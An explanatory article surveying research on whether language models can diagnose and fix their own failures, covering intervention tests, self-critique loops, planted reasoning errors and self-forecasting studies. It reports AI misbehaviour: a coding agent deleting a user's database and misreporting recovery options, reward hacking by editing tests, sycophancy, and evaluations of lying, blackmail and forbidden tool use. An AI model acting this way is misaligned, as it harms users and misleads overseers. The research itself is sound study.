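# Can language models diagnose their own failures and prescribe fixes that work?

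## What self-diagnosis is and how to test it

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict the next word across a huge body of writing, then trained further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. When a model makes a mistake, a user can ask it in ordinary language why it did so and what would prevent the next one, and it will nearly always answer both questions. Self-diagnosis is a model's explanation of what causes one of its own failures. A prescription is the change the model proposes to stop the failure, such as a new instruction or new training data.

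People act on such answers. In July 2025, a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks with software tools) from the company Replit deleted a user's database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told the user, Lemkin, that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, and suspected that the agent had either made up its reply or lacked information about which recovery options existed. The wording of the reply could not show whether a rollback would work, so someone had to try one.

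### Terms

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. It often opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that a developer writes and the user may never see. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular prompt while answering. Developers usually change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A prescribed fix can therefore change the prompt, which takes almost no effort, or the weights, which takes data and computing time and can disrupt other behavior.

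The failures range from reasoning errors, such as a slip in arithmetic, to habits such as sycophancy and reward hacking. Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured it as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Reward hacking is earning a good score without doing the intended work, as when a coding agent edits the tests so that its broken program passes. A reader who knows the subject can spot a reasoning error in a single answer, but often can't spot sycophancy that way, because a model that agrees with a user who happens to be right produces the same text as a model that would have agreed with anything. Telling the two apart requires comparing answers to several versions of the prompt, and the model usually has only one.

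### Four steps and a worked case

Repairing a failure takes four steps: noticing it, naming its cause, proposing a change, and checking that the change works. A model can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Noticing a failure requires knowing the right answer. Naming its cause means claiming what would have happened under other conditions, and proposing a useful change requires some idea of what the model responds to. Checking the change requires an experiment called an intervention test, in which someone runs the model many times before and after making the change and compares the failure counts.

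A typical chat reply combines the first three steps: an admission of the mistake, an explanation that a confusing variable name caused it, and a promise to trace the arithmetic next time. It leaves out the check. The promise also has no way to take effect later, because the conversation doesn't change the model's weights and the next user's prompt won't include the promise unless somebody adds it.

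Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, carried all four steps through on a small coding error, using CHIVE, an automated pipeline that edits prompts and measures the effect. A user had asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which returns this value:

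`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

`Math.random()` returns a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For the call `randomNum(10, 2)`, the program multiplies that fraction by 10, rounds down to a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers to the same prompt misstated the range.

A separate investigator model identified the error and proposed that Gemma had relied on the parameter names, in which "max" suggests a ceiling, instead of following the arithmetic. The investigator then renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, left the arithmetic unchanged and collected 30 fresh answers. Only one contained the error, so the error rate fell from about 87% to 3%, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

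Other renamings strengthen the case. The names `upper` and `lower`, which also suggest a range, triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. If any change of names made the model read more carefully, `upper` and `lower` should have suppressed the error too.

Karvonen and colleagues counted an answer as free of the error if it gave the correct range or no range at all, so some of the 29 good answers could have left the subject out. The result of any intervention test depends on how the experimenter defines the failure, and a fix can score well by making the model avoid the topic.

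A self-diagnosis must also come from the model that made the error. Gemma neither found nor explained the error, so this case shows a good diagnosis but not a self-diagnosis. To test self-diagnosis, one would ask Gemma why it gave the wrong range and check whether its answer identified the names as the cause.

### Why a working fix does not prove the diagnosis

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat the investigator's explanations as established, even when the experiments support them, because they expect many to be partly wrong or to miss important causes. An edit can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

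A diagnosis can be true or false, and the prescribed fix can work or fail, which gives four combinations. In the table, the renaming in the top left is a measured result, and the other three cells are invented variations on the same case.

| | The fix works | The fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The diagnosis is true** | The names mislead the model, and renaming them removes the error. | The names mislead the model, but an instruction to ignore names has no effect. |
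| **The diagnosis is false** | The model blames haste and asks for an instruction to work through a sample call. The sample exposes the error, though the names caused it. | The model blames the length of the script, and a shorter script leaves the error in place. |

Results in the bottom-left cell mislead people because the error goes away after the user follows the model's advice, so the model's reason looks confirmed. This hardly matters to a user who only wants a correct description of the script. It matters to a developer who hopes the fix will carry over to other code, where a sample call may not expose the problem, and it matters more to an auditor who wants to know what drives the model's behavior. Results in the top-right cell can lead to the opposite mistake, in which people reject a correct diagnosis because the fix failed.

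Some prescribed fixes test the diagnosis more strictly than others. Renaming two parameters should help only if the names contributed to the failure, so its success is evidence for that diagnosis. Telling the model to "think carefully before answering" might help whatever the cause, so its success doesn't support any particular diagnosis. Models asked for fixes can easily produce such generic advice.

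A test can separate the value of a diagnosis from the value of making any change at all by comparing the prescribed fix with a control fix, which is a change of the same kind made without the diagnosis. If the model prescribes a new paragraph for the system prompt, the control might be a paragraph of the same length written by someone who knew the task but had seen none of the failures.

Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. Suppose a model fails on 40% of cases. With its own prescription in place, the rate falls to 10%, an improvement of 30 percentage points. With the control fix, it falls to 15%, an improvement of 25 points. The diagnosis earned the difference:

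(40 − 10) − (40 − 15) = 15 − 10 = 5 points

The starting rate cancels out, so only the gap between the two fixes measures what the diagnosis contributed. Reporting the drop from 40% to 10% alone would make that contribution look six times as large as it was. The estimate also depends on the control, because a weak control makes the diagnosis look more useful than it is, and a control whose author happened to guess the cause makes it look worthless.

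A gap of 5 points is also hard to measure. With 30 answers under each fix, as in the `randomNum` case, it amounts to one and a half answers. A difference between 10% and 15% would need roughly 330 answers under each fix to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

The choice of cases can distort the result too. If someone collects prompts that a model failed once, the model will probably fail fewer of them on a second run even without a fix, because some of the original failures were due to chance. And a prompt writer who tries twenty instructions on the same cases and keeps the best will pick one that partly fits the quirks of those cases. A held-out test avoids both problems by measuring the fix on cases that nobody used to find or choose it.

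### How a model could be right about itself

Confabulation is a fluent explanation of one's own behavior that does not rest on its real cause. Researchers suspected that people do this before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behavior using ready-made theories about what usually causes what.

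Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. The training data contains many descriptions like this by human writers.

Nisbett and Wilson also supplied a test that researchers now apply to models. In one experiment they describe, participants read about a job applicant, judged her on several qualities and reported what had influenced each judgment. For intelligence, the reports correlated 0.94 with the true influences, where 1 is a perfect match. Outsiders who had only a summary of the relevant facts did at least as well, reaching 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an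 observer's. People can meet that standard. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that participants choosing between rental homes or movies described their own decision process more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

A correct self-diagnosis from a model can likewise come from four sources, and each has a control that exposes it.

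The simplest way for a model to diagnose its own error is to read the transcript, where any reader could often find the cause. Giving the same transcript to a different model tests whether the diagnosis depends on anything more. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, applied this control to a claim by Comșa and Shanahan, who had asked Gemini to judge whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Comșa and Shanahan counted a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the answer. Song and colleagues compare this to a patient who correctly reports a fever after seeing a thermometer, which requires no inner sense of the fever. In their tests, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences no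 better than that behind other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the setting.

A model can also describe itself accurately by drawing on general knowledge of AI systems. If it has read about chatbots, it can say that it sometimes agrees with users too readily, and this will be true of it because it is true of most chatbots. To isolate this effect, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information in the question the same but replaced "you" with "capable AI agents in general". Across nine behavioral evaluations, answers to the generic question predicted a model's behavior about as well as answers to the personal one. Another version of the control uses what other models say about themselves to predict the target model's behavior.

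A model may also draw on a record of its past behavior, either in the prompt or in its training data. For example, a model may say it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers because its training included many corrections on that task, but another model with the same corrections could reach the same conclusion. To control for this, researchers can give the same record to a different model and compare the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured results under some conditions and asked them to forecast their behavior under others. The forecasts correlated 0.19 with the models' actual behavior, compared with 0.28 for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model given the same record as an outside analyst. The record was useful for forecasting, but the models were no better than the outside analyst at using their own records.

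That leaves privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same transcripts and records lacks. It might come from activations, which never appear in the transcript. Song and colleagues add the condition that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. This condition is practical because there is no special reason to ask the model if an outsider can do as well with no more computation.

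A test for privileged access compares a model's predictions of its own behavior with those of another model given the same information about that behavior. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on examples of its own behavior, with questions such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and asked both to predict the first model's behavior on new tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the results can't be explained by one model being better at the task. More training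 data did not close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%.

The advantage disappeared on a task much closer to self-diagnosis. In predicting whether Llama would give in to hints or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, scored 76.5%. Later results are also mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that models generally learned to explain their own internal computations better than other models did. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would change behavior. They suggest that both models may first have to learn how the target behaves in general, and that any private signal would appear only with more training data. If so, a tie between a model and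 an outside predictor is weaker evidence against privileged access than a clear win for the model is evidence for it.

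## Whether models can find and correct errors in their own answers

Self-diagnosis begins with noticing that something went wrong. Developers usually ask for this through a self-critique loop. They prompt the model to answer a question, then to critique its answer, and then to revise the answer using the critique. The loop can repeat until the model finds no more errors or reaches a set number of rounds. Researchers call the process intrinsic self-correction if the model critiques its answer without outside help, such as an answer key or a search engine.

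The loop requires the model to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the step where the reasoning failed, and repair that step and whatever followed from it. In the `randomNum` case, the model would have to reject the range 2 to 9, find the sentence that treated 10 as a ceiling, and work out the correct range, 2 to 11. It could do all this without knowing that the parameter names caused the error, so a model can correct itself without diagnosing why it failed.

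### How self-critique can lower accuracy

A critique does harm when it rejects a correct answer and the revision puts a wrong one in its place. Over a set of questions, the effect of the loop is:

net change = errors repaired − correct answers spoiled

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct at the start, *r* the share of wrong answers that the loop repairs, and *s* the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then:

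change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × s

In a hypothetical example, a critic flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. Revision then fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and makes half of the flagged correct ones wrong. The table shows the results on 100 questions for a model that starts with 80 correct answers and one that starts with 60.

| | 80 correct at the start | 60 correct at the start |
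|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 14 of 20 | 28 of 40 |
| Correct answers rejected | 16 of 80 | 12 of 60 |
| Errors repaired | 7 | 14 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 8 | 6 |
| Correct at the end | 79 | 68 |

In the first column, the critic judges 78 of the 100 answers correctly, but accuracy still falls because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one. At these rates, the loop raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 78%. A loop that helps one model can therefore lower the accuracy of a better successor unless the critic also improves.

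*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) measured such rates on eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion weights. When the models checked their own answers, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong ones and passed 66.9% of the correct ones. The loop then repaired 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 10.9% of the initially correct ones. With those averages, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 36%, so the loop would make a model with these rates less accurate if it started above that.

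A stricter rule for rejecting answers did not solve the problem. When the experimenters sent an answer back only if all nine checks called it wrong, the loop spoiled 6.0% of correct answers and repaired only 3.5% of wrong ones, which barely changes the break-even point. The loop repaired more answers than it spoiled when Samanta and colleagues restored the first answer if the rounds ran out, or if the model judged its answer wrong but could not find a faulty step.

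### The first claims and their critics

Several papers published in 2023 reported large gains from self-critique. In one, Self-Refine, a model criticized and rewrote its own output over several rounds. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reran similar experiments and found that much of the improvement came from the experimental setup.

Some self-correction experiments used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when revision stopped as soon as the model was right. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy was 74.7% after two rounds. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Stopping at a correct answer prevents the model from changing it to a wrong one, so only the repairs count.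 On multiple-choice questions, the answer key also reveals which option to avoid next. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on these questions with the key and fell to 41.8% without it.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, a model had to write text containing specified words. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44% to 67%, but its critique prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt did. Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, and the first attempt alone scored 81.8%. Having the model critique and revise that attempt lowered the score to 75.1%.

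A loop also gives the model several attempts, which can raise accuracy even if the critiques are useless. Huang and colleagues tested this on a related method in which copies of a model debate each other's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The vote is a control fix because it uses the same number of responses but no criticism.

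In a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the conflicting research on self-correction. They set aside studies that relied on true answers, which a deployed system would not have, and studies that started from needlessly weak prompts. Among the remaining studies, they found no major work in which a prompted model's own feedback improved its answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. They concluded that models could revise well when they received reliable feedback, and that the main difficulty was producing that feedback.

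These findings are about models from 2023 and early 2024, but the objections about answer keys, weak prompts and extra attempts apply to tests of any model.

### Running the program

Running code gives a model feedback that does not depend on its opinion of its own work. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had models write a program, run it, explain it line by line and then revise it. In one example, a model translated a C++ function into Python. The function counts the zeros at the end of a factorial by repeated division. In C++, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, but Python's `/` operator keeps the fraction. In a unit test, which pairs a sample input with the correct output, the Python version returned 1.8 for the input 9 instead of 1. The model then replaced `/` with `//`, which rounds down.

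The failed test showed that the program was wrong, and the stray fraction was a strong clue to where the error was. In this translation task, Chen and colleagues also had the model debug a program only after it failed a test, so the model could not break a program that passed them all. Unit tests and explanations together raised accuracy by up to 12%. On a database task without unit tests, where the model had to judge its own query after explaining it, the gain was 2–3%.

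A program can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Repairing a program after a failed test also doesn't require privileged access to the model that wrote it, since any model could read the same failed test.

### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

Most models now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This lets a model correct itself midway, without a separate critique. Errors that arise naturally are hard to study because an experimenter can't easily tell whether the model missed an error or lacked the knowledge to see it. Several groups have therefore planted errors in reasoning that the model would otherwise handle well.

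Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a solution. Another model then altered the text, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. One problem set overtime pay at 1.2 times the hourly rate, but the altered text used 1.5. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and redid the calculation.

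Small models rarely recovered this way. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the three models with fewer than 30 billion weights fell by an average of 78 percentage points. Three models with 32 billion to 72 billion weights lost 45 points on average. DeepSeek's R1 lost only 7, falling from 96.4% to 89.3%. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to produce long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Its size, 671 billion weights, may explain part of its lead. Training matters too, because QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, scored 66.4%, while the larger Llama scored 43.1%. QwQ scored only 24.0% when the altered opening came from another model, so its self-checking seems to have depended on a familiar style of writing.

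A correct final answer after a planted error does not prove that the model noticed the error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) classified how Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, continued after an altered step. On GSM8K, 94.5% of continuations reached the right answer while silently ignoring the altered step, and only 1.6% stated a correction. This split depends heavily on the instructions given to the model that labeled the continuations. Under different instructions, the share of recoveries labeled as silent ranged from 4% to 89%. Labels for wrong final answers were much more stable, and only 3.9% of the GSM8K continuations ended in a wrong answer. This low error rate is hard to reconcile with the results of Silver and colleagues, in which a larger Gemma model answered only 12.1% of altered problems correctly. The loss in accuracy evidently depends on how experimenters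 choose and plant the error, so neither figure is a general rate of self-correction.

The comparison in Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, avoids part of this difficulty by using each error twice. In one version the wrong statement appears in the user's message, and in the other it appears in the model's own reply. If a model fixes the first and passes over the second, it had the knowledge it needed. Tsui measures the gap as follows:

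blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that the models corrected errors in their own replies 64.5% less often, on average, than the same errors in users' messages. For example, a model that corrects 90% of the errors in users' messages and 30% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 1 − 30/90, or 67%. If these models had any privileged access to their own mistakes, it did not help them correct those mistakes here.

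Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course, while typical examples written by reasoning models contained dozens. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections shrank its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Because "Wait" contains no information about what went wrong, it is a useful control for testing whether a critique's content helps.

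The blind spot is much less apparent in errors that models make unprompted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as a user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which attributing the mistake to a user would not supply. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even for planted errors, and some caught slightly more of them in their own answers than in a user's message.

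### Results with newer models

Results from reasoning models have weakened the pessimistic conclusions of 2023. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) inserted wrong steps, invented facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open models, the largest with 32 billion weights. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of eight attempts, though some insertions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. Recovery also seemed to depend on expressions of doubt, since accuracy fell after a paraphrase that kept the content but removed phrases such as "let me check". The study used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model could recover by solving the problem again. The results are therefore weaker evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

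Full self-critique loops have improved too. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions and word games, and found a gain on every benchmark when they pooled the models' results. The gain varied with how easily a model could check an answer. One set of puzzles asked for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to verify by substitution. On these, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its score from 75.6% to 93.6% without spoiling any correct answers. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model repaired 12.75% of all answers and spoiled 13.25%, a net loss of half a point. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which started at 84% on those questions, repaired 4.0% and spoiled 2.9%.

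Stav and colleagues compared the loop with a single first answer, not a majority vote. Some of the gain could therefore come from the second attempt, as it did in the debate experiments of 2023. Asking a model to reconsider can also lead to needless changes. In a clue-giving word game, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Models have improved more clearly at locating errors. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked models to name the first faulty step in reasoning written by Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4 did best, succeeding 52.9% of the time, while human annotators agreed almost perfectly about the errors. Von Recum and colleagues gave the same five tasks to newer models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored between 64% and 92% depending on the task, compared with 17% to 62% for GPT-4.

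Those tests concern another model's reasoning. When models check their own, the layout of the reasoning makes a large difference. Samanta and colleagues had models write their reasoning one separate step at a time and then look for the first wrong step. The models picked that step or an earlier one in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when they had written continuous text. Restarting from before the first error was two to four times as likely to produce a correct result as restarting from a point that still contained it. Three stronger models judged where the first error was, and all three agreed only about half the time, so the comparison between layouts is more reliable than the percentages. Long tasks remain harder, and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that even frontier models struggle to find where a long agent run went wrong.

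Repairing a correctly located error may help little if the model can't do the rest of the problem. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had another model locate errors in the work of two recent open models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They then gave the faulty step to the model that had made the error, as a separate question, four times. Only about 16% of the errors recurred in at least half of those attempts. Since the models did not reliably repeat most of their errors, blaming a fixed gap in knowledge would often have been wrong. Repairing one of the recurring errors raised success by 23 to 24 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. Across all the problems, which included much harder ones, success rose only from 6% to 11%.

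## How well models forecast their own behavior

A model that catches an error in one answer may still not know where it tends to make errors. A developer trying to reduce sycophancy, for example, needs to know which topics lead the model to give in to users. Testing every topic takes far more work than asking the model. The model's answer is a self-prediction, a forecast of how it will behave in a given situation, and researchers can score it against what the model then does.

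### Nine behaviors and twelve model entries

Blandfort and Pawar collected such forecasts between June and August 2026. Six of their twelve entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six came from three models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, each tested with and without brief reasoning before the answer.

Seven of the nine evaluations measured sycophancy, reward hacking, demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, use of forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, blackmail or similar acts in invented workplace crises, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The other two used a simulated airline help desk to measure how often the model broke the airline's rules and how often it transferred the customer to a human.

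Each evaluation has several conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The experimenters give the model 20 questions per subject and record the share of its correct answers that it abandons under pushback. They also ask the model to forecast that share.

The score is the correlation between forecast and measured failure rates across conditions. A model scores well if its forecasts are higher for the conditions where it fails more often, even if they are too low overall. For example, forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% for true rates of 40%, 50% and 60% would score a perfect 1. A model that gives the same forecast for every condition scores 0.

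Measured rates also contain luck. With 20 questions in a subject, one more abandoned answer moves the rate by at least 5 percentage points, and no forecaster could predict that. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect forecaster could expect, and dropped cases where noise outweighed real variation. They chose the wording of their questions on separate data and scored the held-out test split only once, with these average results:

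| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | 0.35 |
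| Average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

In one example of a near-zero correlation, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time in every subject, which doesn't help a developer find the subjects where it gives in most. When it saw the exact questions, its forecasts correlated 0.20 with its behavior. The average rate at which other models gave in correlated 0.37 with Llama's behavior, and can be calculated without asking Llama anything. Some models rated themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most.

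### Whose behavior the forecasts describe

Seeing the exact items improved the forecasts. Asking about "you" did not clearly improve them, because the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Other models' answers did better by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain, but an average of several forecasts tends to beat a single one because individual errors partly cancel.

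A one-to-one comparison avoids that advantage. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' forecasts about themselves correlated 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, so the forecasts described other models almost as well. In a separate check, the six smaller models forecast one another's exam accuracy by name. Llama's forecasts for itself correlated 0.07 with its scores across subjects, while the other five models' forecasts for Llama correlated between 0.29 and 0.50.

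Such ties mean little if all models behave alike, because then there is nothing about a particular model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know with this formula:

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

*r* is the correlation between a model's behavior and the average behavior of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or about 56%. For exam accuracy, the estimated share was only about 4% because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge there is almost no evidence that models lack it. For demographic bias, the share was about three quarters, yet the personal and generic questions tied at 0.26 when models saw the exact items.

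The share was highest, at about 97%, for breaking the airline's rules. Other models' behavior did not help predict this, so self-knowledge had the most to add, but self-predictions reached only 0.11. This result is hard to interpret because the test split contained just seven tasks and the models saw only the opening state of conversations that could run to 40 steps. A model might know its own habits and still be unable to foresee where a long conversation would lead. The five evaluations where the question contained everything that defined the test provide stronger evidence.

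Models' forecasts from the exact items still correlated 0.12 with their behavior after controlling for the other models' average behavior. The remaining correlation might reflect self-knowledge, or it might come from a reading of the questions that these particular comparison models did not share.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models forecast their own behavior mostly from general knowledge of AI assistants, and note that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. Among the smaller models, forecasts of demographic bias correlated 0.74 with one another but only 0.35 with each model's own behavior.

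### The flattering shift

Models forecast better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, they forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. The gap shrank to 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exams, they forecast their own accuracy to be 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it lacks the safeguard their preregistered claims have.

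Asking models about AI agents in general, instead of about themselves, removes much of the bias in their forecasts but doesn't make individual forecasts more precise. Across all nine evaluations, models understated rates by an average of 19 points when asked about themselves and 7 points when asked about agents in general, but the typical error was about the same size, at 25 and 27 points. On reward hacking, models' forecasts about themselves were more accurate, averaging 2 points below the measured rate, while their forecasts for agents in general were 31 points too high.

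The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. Models tend to answer "Would you" questions with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", which becomes a forecast of 0%. When the question is about agents in general, they tend to estimate a frequency. When the smaller models saw the exact items, 27% of paired answers gave zero for the model itself and a higher number for agents in general, while 3% did the reverse.

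Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated its average rate of reward hacking at 75% when the question described the situation loosely, but at 0% when the question spelled out that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points. This matters for self-diagnosis because a developer who asks a model about a failure usually has to name it.

Models might be able to predict their behavior but withhold the answer. To test this on four of the evaluations, Blandfort and Pawar gave some of the models lists of behaviors and asked only how many they would engage in, so that no answer admitted to any particular behavior. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behavior should then reveal how often the models expect to engage in it. The resulting rates had no correlation with actual behavior. Slang that treated misbehavior as normal drew useful admissions from one model in one evaluation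 but failed on the others.

### Larger models and models trained on their own record

Frontier models did not forecast their own behavior detectably better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. A real improvement is therefore still possible, but Blandfort and Pawar had planned to make a stronger claim than the data supported. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves somewhat better, though the trend could be due to chance. When frontier models saw the exact items, their forecasts matched the behavior of smaller models about as well as their own.

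Several frontier models never misbehaved in some of the agentic tests, so there was no variation to forecast. These models may be safer, or they may have recognized the tests, and the results don't show which.

A developer could instead teach a model about itself by fine-tuning it on its measured behavior. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models that differ widely in their bias toward saying yes. They measured the bias as how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training improved the models' forecasts of this one narrow habit. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation between forecast and measured bias rose from −0.17 to about 0.7 on categories of questions left out of training.

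But fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the behavior. Llama's bias toward yes moved by an average of 27 percentage points during training, so the trained model partly described its behavior before training. Gemma 4 31B's bias moved by only 5 points, and its description stayed close to its actual behavior. So the developer has to measure the behavior again after training, and may need more rounds of training until the description matches the behavior.

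Training can also raise the score without teaching any self-knowledge. On demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.22 after fine-tuning. But the average behavior of other models, which this training did not change, also became a better predictor of Llama's behavior, by 0.13. Llama's behavior had become more typical, which accounted for more than half of the apparent gain.

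The gains from training did not transfer between tasks. Training on single prompts, as Binder and colleagues did, raised Llama's accuracy in predicting features of its next answer from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reports rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. The activations for one prompt may already contain information about the coming answer, and training can teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations doesn't appear in the activations for any single prompt, so the model can only memorize it.

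### Traits that fine-tuning has just installed

Models do better at describing traits that researchers have recently given them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior without any description of it, and the models could then describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three experiments with open models, training one to prefer gambles to guaranteed payments, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer the other person in a conversation into saying a secret word.

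The test questions were direct, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The gambling model described itself correctly in every answer, the coding model in 82–85% of answers, and the word-game model in 56–72%, depending on the word and the method of fine-tuning.

Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same self-descriptions without fine-tuning by adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. The set for gambling had almost nothing in common with the set for insecure code. This suggests that training may push a model toward the idea of risk in general. Such a push could affect both which gambles the model chooses and how it answers questions about risk, without the model using any knowledge of its past choices.

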